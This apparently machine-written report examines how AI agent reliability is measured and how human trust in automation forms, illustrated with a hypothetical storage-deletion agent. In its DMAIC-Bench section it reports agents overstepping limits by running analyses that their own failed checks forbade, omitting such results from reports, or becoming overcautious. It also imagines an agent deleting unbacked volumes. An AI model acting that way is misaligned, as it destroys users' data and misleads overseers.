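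The 0.81 is a score, not a probability, and GPT-5.2 failed two runs in five. The score is high partly because robustness measures an agent's accuracy under disturbance relative to its own accuracy in normal conditions, so an agent that is equally mediocre in both loses no points. GPT-5.2's discrimination score was 0.567, where 0.5 is guessing, which means that given one task it had solved and one it had failed, it was more confident about the solved one only slightly more than half the time.

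The accuracy and consistency figures also give rough estimates of pass@k and pass^k. They fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, with 47 successes in 78 runs, but not the five runs that the paper describes. If there were three runs, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and succeeded every time on twelve or thirteen. That gives a pass^3 of 46% or 50% and a pass@3 of 69% or 73%. GPT-5.2 therefore resembles agent B more than agent A, because it solved most tasks either every time or never. If every task had been equally hard, the same accuracy would have produced a pass@3 of 94% and a pass^3 of 22%.

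Discussions of agents often cite a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%. In *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, these figures come from a made-up flight-rebooking agent that is assumed to succeed 70% of the time, and are calculated as 1 − 0.3³ and 0.7³. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) presents the same two numbers as something that "empirical testing reveals" about one agent on one set of tasks, and cites an article on testing methods by a company called Digital Applied.

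Someone may have measured the exact pair of numbers in the popular example, but to count as a finding, it needs a named agent, a named set of tasks and a stated number of runs. The result would also be surprising, because an agent would have to be about equally likely to succeed on every task to get both numbers, and real benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones. The gap between pass@k and pass^k was 23 percentage points for GPT-5.2, compared with 63 in the popular example.

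### How far the Princeton results reach

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and neither involves administering live computer systems. Princeton's *Key Findings* warns that the same agent can be reliable on one kind of task and unreliable on another, so a good score on customer service is weak evidence of how safely an agent would delete disks. The researchers also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for each benchmark, and a different one might change the results. The model that judged rule violations can make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in use, because some agents work best with more randomness.

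Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scores is partly a matter of taste. They didn't use the classical engineering definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, because it requires an agreed idea of failure and a known mix of tasks. They argue that agents currently have neither. This seems right for agents in general, but a company with one agent and one job is better placed, since it can decide what counts as a wrong deletion and look up which volumes it has.

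One of the two objections they answer is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They agree that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways.

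The reply is weaker for a team with a fixed job, because harder benchmarks don't make that job harder, and accuracy on it may well approach 100%. At 99% accuracy, pass^8 is at least 92%, so the objection is nearly correct for a job that comes up eight times. It fails again when the job is repeated many more times. An agent with 99% accuracy could have a pass^200 anywhere between 13% and 99%, and only repeated runs on the same tasks can narrow that range.

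The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that people can weight the scores, or leave some out, to suit the use. The order in which the storage agent reads logs and tags hardly matters as long as it deletes the right volumes, though a fixed order would make its records easier to audit. But letting people choose the weights also lets a vendor choose ones that favor its product.

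They also argue that their scores could have given warning of several well-known failures of deployed AI products. But they didn't test those products before the failures. They looked at what had gone wrong and picked the scores that should have caught it, which is much easier than predicting the failures.

### Results from newer models

The best models can now answer simple questions almost perfectly on a single try, but they are less reliable when they have to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and across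 the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%.

Part of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent answers at 97% accuracy are all correct only 89% of the time. But the models clearly had the ability, since each of the top five could get an answer right at least once in every family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on visual perception than on text.

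Kelly and colleagues deliberately began each family with a question that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, and where a wrong answer would look absurd to an ordinary person. The results therefore understate how reliable models are on everyday questions. The tests also covered only single answers without tools, so they describe the model inside an agent but not how the surrounding software affects its reliability. The contrast between variants is the useful part for the storage team, because questions about volumes with slightly different names are also close variants of each other.

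Agents do far worse on long analytical work. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 tasks modelled on industrial quality-control projects, with three attempts at each task. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both newer than any model in the Princeton study. Across the agents, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

Those two ranges are closer together than they would be if failures were random. An agent with a pass@3 of 37% and the same chance of success on every task would have a pass^3 of only 0.3%. These agents mostly solved the same tasks and failed the same ones each time, so more attempts or a checker that picked the best attempt wouldn't have helped much.

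The agents failed mostly when they should have stopped or changed course. In each project, an agent has to run a check before it goes on to the next analysis, such as whether a measuring gauge is accurate enough to trust. Peng and colleagues built matched pairs of situations that differed only in the data, so that the check passed in one and failed in the other. The agents continued in 92% of the cases where they should have, but stopped or changed course in only 19% of the cases that required it. In 174 cases, an agent reported the failed check correctly and then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out.

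A storage agent with the same habit would look for a snapshot, correctly note that none existed, and delete the volume anyway. It would probably do this every time, and so receive a high consistency score.

An agent failed if it ran a forbidden calculation, even if it left the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed 32 such failures found that the final report relied on the bad result in 17 of them. In the other 15, the agent had withheld the result or found an acceptable alternative. This rule may be too harsh for work that only produces a report, but it suits deletion better, because leaving a deletion out of the report doesn't undo it.

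When Peng and colleagues told the agents that justified stopping counted as finishing the job, GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in 79% of the cases where it should have stopped or diverted, up from 23%. But it also became too cautious, and its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other twelve agents stayed below 50% on the stopping decisions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. A 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models, but it is far below what most people would accept from an agent that works unattended. A model with that success rate could have a pass^8 of 0.4%, if it succeeds half the time on every task of that length, or 50%, if it always succeeds on half of the tasks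 and always fails on the rest. The tasks that it would complete 99% of the time are shorter, but the 50% figure alone isn't enough to work out how much shorter, because that depends on how steeply success declines as tasks get longer.

### What pass^k leaves out

pass^k treats every failure as the same event. An agent that deletes one empty test volume by mistake and an agent that deletes the customer database have each failed once, and the failure lowers both scores equally. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, and someone corrects it in a few seconds. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct. If their failures were spread over the tasks in the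 same way, the two agents would have exactly the same pass^8.

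## How people generalise from one success to other tasks

Repeated tests measure an agent only on the tasks they include, and the live account will contain things the test account never had, such as a standby copy of the customer database that has sat unattached for a year. Nobody has seen the storage agent deal with one. But the team saw it trace two obscure volumes to a monthly report, and someone will probably argue that an agent clever enough to do that will recognise a standby database. People constantly reason this way about each other, and it mostly works. For example, an engineer who can repair a corrupted database can almost certainly restart a server.

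### How one answer changes beliefs about another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) gave this step a name, the human generalization function, and measured it in a survey. Suppose a person believes that a model f will answer question x correctly with probability b(x | f). The person then sees how the model answered a different question, x′, and the belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The function describes how people arrive at the second belief. The change in belief is

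Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

If the storage team gave its agent a 60% chance of recognising the standby database before the demonstration and an 80% chance afterwards, Δ is 20 percentage points.

The survey collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw a model's answer to another question, and then revised the estimate. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates. People learn little about a model's arithmetic, for example, from its correct answer about a television sitcom. The researchers then concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, so the full set of answers doesn't measure how often people generalise in ordinary use.

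The pilot result gives the storage team little reassurance, because random pairs mostly join unrelated subjects. A success should change beliefs most when two tasks look like the same job, as clearing out a test account and clearing out a live one do.

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the survey responses. The model's predicted chance of a change in belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one of their examples, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour changed what people expected on a hard chemistry question, while a correct answer had little effect.

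### A better model that does worse

How people generalise matters because they choose which jobs to give a model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user tries both, correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the second can do any mathematics.

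Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the first model 100 questions, and it answers them all correctly. The user gives the second model 300 questions, and it answers 100 of them incorrectly. The second model's error rate is 33%, compared with 0% for the first, although it can answer every question the first model can and more.

The second model also gives twice as many correct answers, so if leaving a question unanswered does no harm, it is worse only when a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Deleting volumes easily meets that condition, since keeping an unused disk for another month costs very little and deleting a live one could destroy the company's data.

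To see whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched the models' answers. If b is how likely people thought a model was to answer a question correctly, a right answer added b to its score and a wrong one added α(1 − b), where α sets the weight on mistakes. They then divided the total by its highest possible value. With α = 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. With α = 99, which corresponds to a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, Alpaca scored 0.392 and GPT-4 scored 0.379. The researchers concluded that larger models can make people overconfident where mistakes are serious.

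The evidence for that conclusion is fairly thin. At the strict setting (α = 99), the scores of all eight models lie within 0.013 of each other, and they are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that BERT predicted. Nearly all the weight at this setting falls on the questions a model got wrong, so the scores mean roughly that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance on questions the models went on to fail. A user who insisted on 99% would presumably have relied on neither model.

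The individual mistakes are more convincing because they come from survey respondents. People who saw the model Llama-2 70B solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got an arithmetic question wrong. Others saw it keep track of football players as they swapped positions, but it failed an almost identical puzzle.

All eight models are now obsolete. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but their abilities are still uneven. In 2026 models solved open problems in mathematics, while the best of them still failed questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that people find easy. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related problem called "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For example, it may define metaphor correctly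 but fail to recognise one. Similarly, a storage agent may explain perfectly why a standby database matters and still delete it.

More recent theory supports the idea that overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of a better model. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a larger AI improves their joint output. If the worker overrates it, a larger AI can, within some range, make the output worse, because the worker cuts back too far on their own effort. Underrating the AI only slows the improvement. Because these results come from a mathematical model and not an experiment, they show how the reversal could happen but not how often it does.

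### Judging AI by what is hard for people

Success on a hard job impresses people more than success on an easy one, and this is reasonable when they are judging other people. Suppose a strong engineer gets 95% of easy jobs and 60% of hard jobs right, while a weak one gets 80% and 20%. The strong engineer is three times as likely as the weak one to succeed on a hard job, but only about 1.2 times as likely to succeed on an easy one, so success on a hard job is better evidence of skill. Failure is more informative on easy jobs, where the weak engineer is four times as likely to fail as the strong one, compared with twice as likely on hard jobs.

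This reasoning goes wrong if the tasks that are hard for people aren't the ones that are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this mistake human projection. In their model, the difficulty a person perceives is λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI), where a higher λ means more projection.

One study of how people generalise used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 got 82% of them right, and its mistakes were unrelated to how many people failed each problem. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people failed. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered their estimate of another person's chances of solving it by about 6.5 points and their estimate of ChatGPT's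 by about 3.2. The correct adjustment for ChatGPT was practically zero.

A second experiment tested whether experience would correct the mistake. Participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, half on easy problems and half on hard ones, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose one or the other for ten more problems of each type.

| | Person succeeds | AI succeeds | Better choice |
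|---|---|---|---|
| Problems easy for people | 78% | 66% | Person |
| Problems hard for people | 23% | 66% | AI |

When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15% did, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. The groups were small, at 59 and 58 people, and the researchers had picked the success rates to make overuse as likely as possible. Overuse also lowered the expected score only slightly, from 14.4 correct answers out of twenty with the best split to 13.2 with the AI used for every problem.

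People find it hard to trace a volume through months of logs to a forgotten report, so an agent that does it makes a strong impression. The storage team may never think to test whether the agent notices a "do not delete" label on a volume, because people notice such labels so easily.

People also seem to expect an AI's abilities on different tasks to be correlated. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every twelve questions, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were roughly as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

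Participants who never saw their partner's results expected an AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the real scores after every round learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they still expected its scores to be much more closely related across topics than a person's. Even after all sixteen rounds, their estimates for each topic were too close to the AI's overall average. Someone who thinks this way will overrate an AI most on its weakest topic. If that topic were deleting databases, the largest error would also do the most damage.

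The study dates from January 2023, and people may have learned since, but a more recent experiment that measured something slightly different gives some reason to doubt that they have. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), people made economic decisions, such as how much risk to take, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice, and participants with more experience of AI predicted no better. An engineer who would always ask a volume's owner before deleting it might therefore assume, without checking, that the agent would ask too.

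### One assistant, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether trust carries over between tasks. In the study, 240 people worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks, in every possible order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

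A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task about 3 points higher. Part of that could reflect temperament, since people who generally trust automation would give higher estimates throughout. But the assistant's accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left the earlier estimate out of the calculation. Temperament can't easily explain that, because the order of the tasks was random.

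Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the three accuracies were unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants didn't know how the researchers had set the accuracies, and with real models, doing well on one task is often some evidence of doing well on another. Carrying over three points in ten might be reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when the next task is the one the assistant gets right only 30% of the time.

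Within each task, people changed their estimates too slowly, moving them about half as far as a Bayesian would. The Bayesian in this comparison treats a starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations. If someone starts at 50%, with a belief worth four observations, one correct answer should raise the estimate by (1 − 0.5)/(4 + 1), or 10 percentage points.

People in this experiment gave each new result too little weight, so their starting opinions lasted too long. This complicates the idea that people overreact to one impressive success. The starting opinions varied a good deal, and each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting estimate about 8 points higher. A storage team of enthusiasts might approve the agent after a good demonstration largely because they had nearly decided beforehand.

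By the study's estimates, raising someone's belief in the assistant by 50 points would roughly double the odds that they let it answer for them, while confidence in their own ability made people do more of the work themselves.

### What an overestimated success rate changes

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out what a rational worker would do with such a belief. The worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If the AI itself costs nothing to run, the worker's gain from handing over a task without checking is

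C − (b + ℓ)(p_w − p_a)

Here C is the cost of the worker's own effort, b is the benefit of success, ℓ is the loss from failure, and p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI. In the paper's standard example, b is 8, ℓ is 6, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The second term is then (8 + 6) × (0.75 − 0.65) = 1.4, so unchecked delegation is worthwhile only if C exceeds 1.4.

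If the worker believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.7. A worker whose effort costs 1, and who is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile, would do the task by hand if they knew the true success rate. Believing the inflated rate, this worker hands the task over and expects to gain 0.3, but loses 0.4. The employer, who has more at stake, loses 2.3.

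Overestimating the AI also makes checking look less useful. The worker expects 30% of the results to be wrong when 35% are, so the benefit of looking for errors seems a seventh smaller than it is. A wrong belief also does more damage when the stakes are higher. A five-point overestimate shifts the apparent gain by 0.7 when the difference between success and failure is worth 14, and by 50 when it is worth 1,000.

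In this model, a worker who catches a mistake does the task again. Redoing the task can't restore a deleted volume that has no backup, so the storage team would have to check the agent's list before the agent deletes anything. The model also shows that even a worker with perfectly accurate beliefs may delegate too much, because the employer bears most of the loss.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model using data from one clinician who read chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. The difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't present the exercise as a test of their theory.

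### When people see the errors

There is also good evidence that people reject systems they should use. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 participants in total. In the first, participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first saw how 15 of a statistical model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how their own had turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

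The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat a human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, cites a survey of 240 firms in which many used no forecasting algorithms, although those that did made fewer errors.

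In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report the opposite preference, for algorithmic over human judgment, and point out that many people already rely on algorithms for things like travel and films. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that human projection could explain some of the conflict between these findings, since it makes people too optimistic after some results and too pessimistic after others.

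The researchers tested the pessimistic side with a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 parents and expectant parents saw conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some of the mistakes were more like ones a person would make. Asked which car seat to buy, for instance, a chatbot might make the understandable mistake of explaining where in the car to install one, or the stranger mistake of recommending a brand of baby food. Among participants who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. The strange mistakes therefore put some people off a chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful.

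Aversion to errors is compatible with overconfidence after a demonstration. Forecasts of students' results are almost never exactly right, so anyone who watched the statistical model saw it make mistakes, whereas a team that watches one chosen success sees no mistakes. Colleagues who saw only the storage agent's best run could therefore trust it too much, while colleagues who saw the same agent keep a disk plainly labelled "empty" could trust it too little.

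### From a belief to a permission

None of these experiments measured whether people grant an agent destructive access after a good demonstration. Participants predicted answers, or decided who should answer a question or make a forecast, and a bad decision could cost them a small bonus at most. People who let an AI answer a trivia question might still insist on approving every deletion. Or they might be less careful at work than in an experiment, if checking takes time and somebody else owns the data.

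A direct test would need engineers who look after real systems. Some would see one successful cleanup, and others would see the same cleanup along with the nine failed attempts. Researchers would then record which permissions each engineer gave the agent on a system with data worth protecting. Comparing an impressive success with a routine one would show whether projection affects permissions as well as predictions. The experiment would not cover agents that can delete data because of a default setting or a forgotten credential, since people may never have formed a belief about those agents.

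## How trust changes with repeated success and rare failure

Suppose the storage team puts off its decision and watches the agent for a month. Each morning someone reads the log of the night's deletions and finds nothing wrong. By the end of the month, the team will probably trust the agent more and read the log faster. Psychologists studied this kind of trust long before language models existed, mostly among people who work with autopilots, alarms and factory machines.

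Researchers who study automation distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation that isn't good enough for the job, and disuse is ignoring automation that would have helped. Lee and See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, which depends on calibrated trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

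*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) summarises Lee and See's theory, in which people judge a machine by its performance, the process it follows and the purpose its designers had. A team can learn about an agent's performance from a month of clean logs, but much less about its process, because a careless agent can produce the same logs as a careful one.

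People who haven't yet seen a machine work often assume it is close to perfect, an expectation known as the perfect automation schema. Lucas and colleagues contrast this with how people treat strangers, whom they usually prefer to watch for a while before trusting them. A visible error is supposed to destroy the assumption for good and lead to disuse, a pattern similar to the algorithm aversion described earlier.

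Studies have found both disuse and misuse of automated aids. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people compared faces with help from a system that was right 95% of the time. They could have matched its score by copying every answer, but even those who trusted it did worse. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence of misuse. Aids that are less than about 70% to 75% reliable can leave people worse off than having no aid, yet people often use poor aids to save effort.

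### Trust that doesn't follow reliability

If people calibrated their trust well, it would rise as a system improved and fall as it got worse. Three experiments by overlapping groups of researchers tested whether it does. Participants looked at pictures made of two colours in nearly equal amounts and decided which colour there was more of, with advice from an automated aid. Over the course of 300 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

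The earliest of the three was *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues. Trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid improved from chance to perfect accuracy. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) then ran a version in which people answered, saw the aid's advice and could change their answer. The 80 participants analysed rated their trust every ten pictures, and it stayed flat in both groups.

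One possible explanation was that nobody had told the participants the right answers. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave another 80 people the answer after every picture, and their trust still didn't follow reliability.

| Experiment | Right answers shown | Trust as the aid improved | Trust as the aid got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
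| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell | Fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Flat | Flat |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Flat, and lower throughout | Flat, and higher throughout |

The last row suggests that first impressions last. People whose aid began perfect and ended up no better than guessing still trusted it more at the end than the other group trusted an aid that had become perfect. But the statistical test appears to have treated each person's six blocks of pictures as if they came from different people, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

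Behaviour followed reliability somewhat better. When people disagreed with the aid in Holland and colleagues' experiment, they switched to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The switching rate changed by about 2 or 3 percentage points for every 10-point change in reliability. Neither trend was statistically clear by itself, but the difference between them was. People's final answers also became more accurate as the aid improved, but this is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because accuracy would also have risen if they had followed the aid equally often throughout.

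In all three experiments, people's stated trust was a poor guide to how well the aid was working. Trust can even move in the opposite direction from performance. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* reports that trust in a robot fell after a block of error-free trials and rose after the robot had made mistakes, which the researchers hadn't expected.

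### Brief failures in a driving simulator

Choosing the wrong colour has no real consequences, so these experiments can't show how people respond to danger. In *How Can I Trust You* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people each took three drives of about fifteen minutes in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway. They could watch YouTube, but remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time.

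The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and a few slight swerves within the lane. The researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well this second drive went.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

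Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. But the swerves also made the car drive worse, and drivers presumably lost some trust in it for that reason.

On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about twenty seconds, and drivers' trust dropped immediately. Among those who experienced the swerves early, trust fully recovered before the drive ended, within about eleven minutes of the second swerve. They went back to watching the video even sooner. This is evidence against the idea that one visible error permanently destroys trust in a machine.

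The researchers worry mainly that drivers miss the benefits of automation while their trust recovers. The bigger problem seems to be how quickly it recovers, because nobody had repaired the car. A car that swerves twice every fifteen minutes, on average, has about a one in four chance of going any given ten minutes without swerving. Similarly, a storage team that finds a bad deletion on Monday may be relaxed again by Friday, after four clean nights, although the agent's model and instructions have not changed.

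### Why studies of early and late failures disagree

In the simulator, trust dropped by 31% on average after early failures and by 35% after late ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some earlier studies had found that early failures damage trust more, while others had found that late ones do. Ebinger and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to when and how researchers measured trust.

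Suppose someone does twenty tasks with an agent and rates their trust in it after each one. Trust normally stands at 80 out of 100, drops to 50 after a failure, and recovers by 6 points with each success. The agent fails once, on either the third task or the twentieth.

| What the researchers report | Early failure | Late failure | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust at the end | 80 | 50 | Late failures are worse |
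| Average trust over all twenty tasks | 75.5 | 78.5 | Early failures are worse |
| Drop straight after the failure | 30 | 30 | Timing doesn't matter |

The person reacts the same way to an early failure and a late one, but a questionnaire at the end of the session measures trust before it has had time to recover from the late failure. An average over the session includes all of the recovery from the early failure but hardly any of the recovery from the late one.

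In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI system's judgments of 14 images, then measured their trust with a questionnaire. Participants took the role of either military operators or social media moderators, and for most of them the system wrongly flagged one harmless image. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. The clear differences were all in the military scenario. People who saw the error first saw thirteen correct judgments before rating their trust, so the result fits the top row of the table.

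But measurement can't explain everything. *When algorithms err* reports two experiments in which an early error substantially and persistently reduced people's use of an algorithm, while a late error had a smaller, temporary effect. In the example above, the early failure does no lasting damage. Perhaps people who have little experience of an algorithm when it errs have less reason to give it another chance. The timing of the error stopped mattering when users had more control over how to use the predictions. That may be why timing made no difference to drivers who could take the wheel whenever they liked.

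A storage team that meets after three quiet weeks could therefore decide differently from one that meets the morning after a mistake, even if both have seen the same number of failures. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by arranging a system's outputs to end on a good one. A vendor running a trial could do the same by choosing the order of the tasks.

### Learning the odds from a description or from experience

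Everyone in the simulator saw the car fail, but a team may watch an agent for weeks without seeing the failure that matters. People who read the odds of a rare event tend to choose as though it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it from experience tend to choose as though it were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a set of gambles. One was a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could click them as often as they liked to see what each produced before making the choice that counted.

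Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had clicked the buttons. Students in the second group typically stopped after about 15 clicks, or about seven per button. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

Later studies found smaller differences. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) cites an average difference of 18.7 points when one option is safe and the other risky, and 7 points when both are risky. Differences of this size could still matter for the storage agent. An engineer may worry too much after reading that it gets one deletion in a thousand wrong, or too little after watching it for a few nights.

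### Failures that nobody has met yet

One cause of the gap is that people who take small samples often never see the rare event. If an agent fails once in a hundred tries, the chance of seeing no failure in 20 tries is 0.99^20, or 82%. It takes 69 tries to have an even chance of seeing one. Rarer events require an impractical number of tries. Hertwig and Wulff describe a vaccine that causes a seizure in 2 of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a case.

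The 18% of observers who see a failure in 20 tries also misjudge the agent, because one failure in 20 suggests a failure rate of 5% when the true rate is 1%. Most teams would see no failures and conclude that the agent is better than it is, while a few unlucky ones would conclude that it is much worse.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that this accounts for almost all of the 2004 result. When they compared each student's choices in the original data with the outcomes that student had seen, most choices fitted the ordinary theory, in which people give rare events too much weight. In the gamble described above, for instance, 12 of the 25 clicking students had seen the large loss less often than expected, and all 12 gambled. Only six of the other 13 did. When Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them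 to estimate the odds, the estimates closely matched what the students had seen.

If that were the only cause, more experience would cure the problem.

### Failures that people have met and discount

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested whether people who learn the odds from experience still choose differently from people who read them when there is no sampling error. In one experiment, 121 students chose between a gamble with a rare large prize and a safer one. Some read the odds, and others drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, so their samples matched the odds exactly. Of those who read the odds, 56% chose the gamble with the rare prize, compared with 38% of those who drew the balls.

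In a second experiment, 24 students chose in each of 100 rounds between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble that usually lost nothing but sometimes lost 20. They all saw the same sequence, with 15 large losses, so choosing either option every time would have lost 300 points. They gambled 74% of the time. In the second half, they also estimated the chance of a large loss in the next round, and they gambled even though they overestimated the danger. Their estimates averaged 27%, well above the 16% they had seen up to then.

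The order of the losses weakens this finding, because ten of the fifteen large losses came in the first 41 rounds. In the last 50 rounds, gambling every time would have lost only 100 points and playing safe would have lost 150, so the students' choices were better than their estimates. They may just have been responding to recent results. Recency also mattered in the 2004 experiment, where the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices and the first half predicted 59%. A rare failure is seldom recent, so anyone who relies mainly on the past week will tend to ignore it, even after years of experience.

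The possibility of a rare disaster may not deter a team much, even if the disaster would be memorable. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested 250 people on choices that included one between a certain loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the game. After plenty of practice, people took the risk 79% of the time. In a comparable choice where the rare bad outcome was winning nothing, they took it 91% of the time. The more severe outcome reduced risk-taking only modestly, but losing 40 points in a game is a poor stand-in for losing a company's data.

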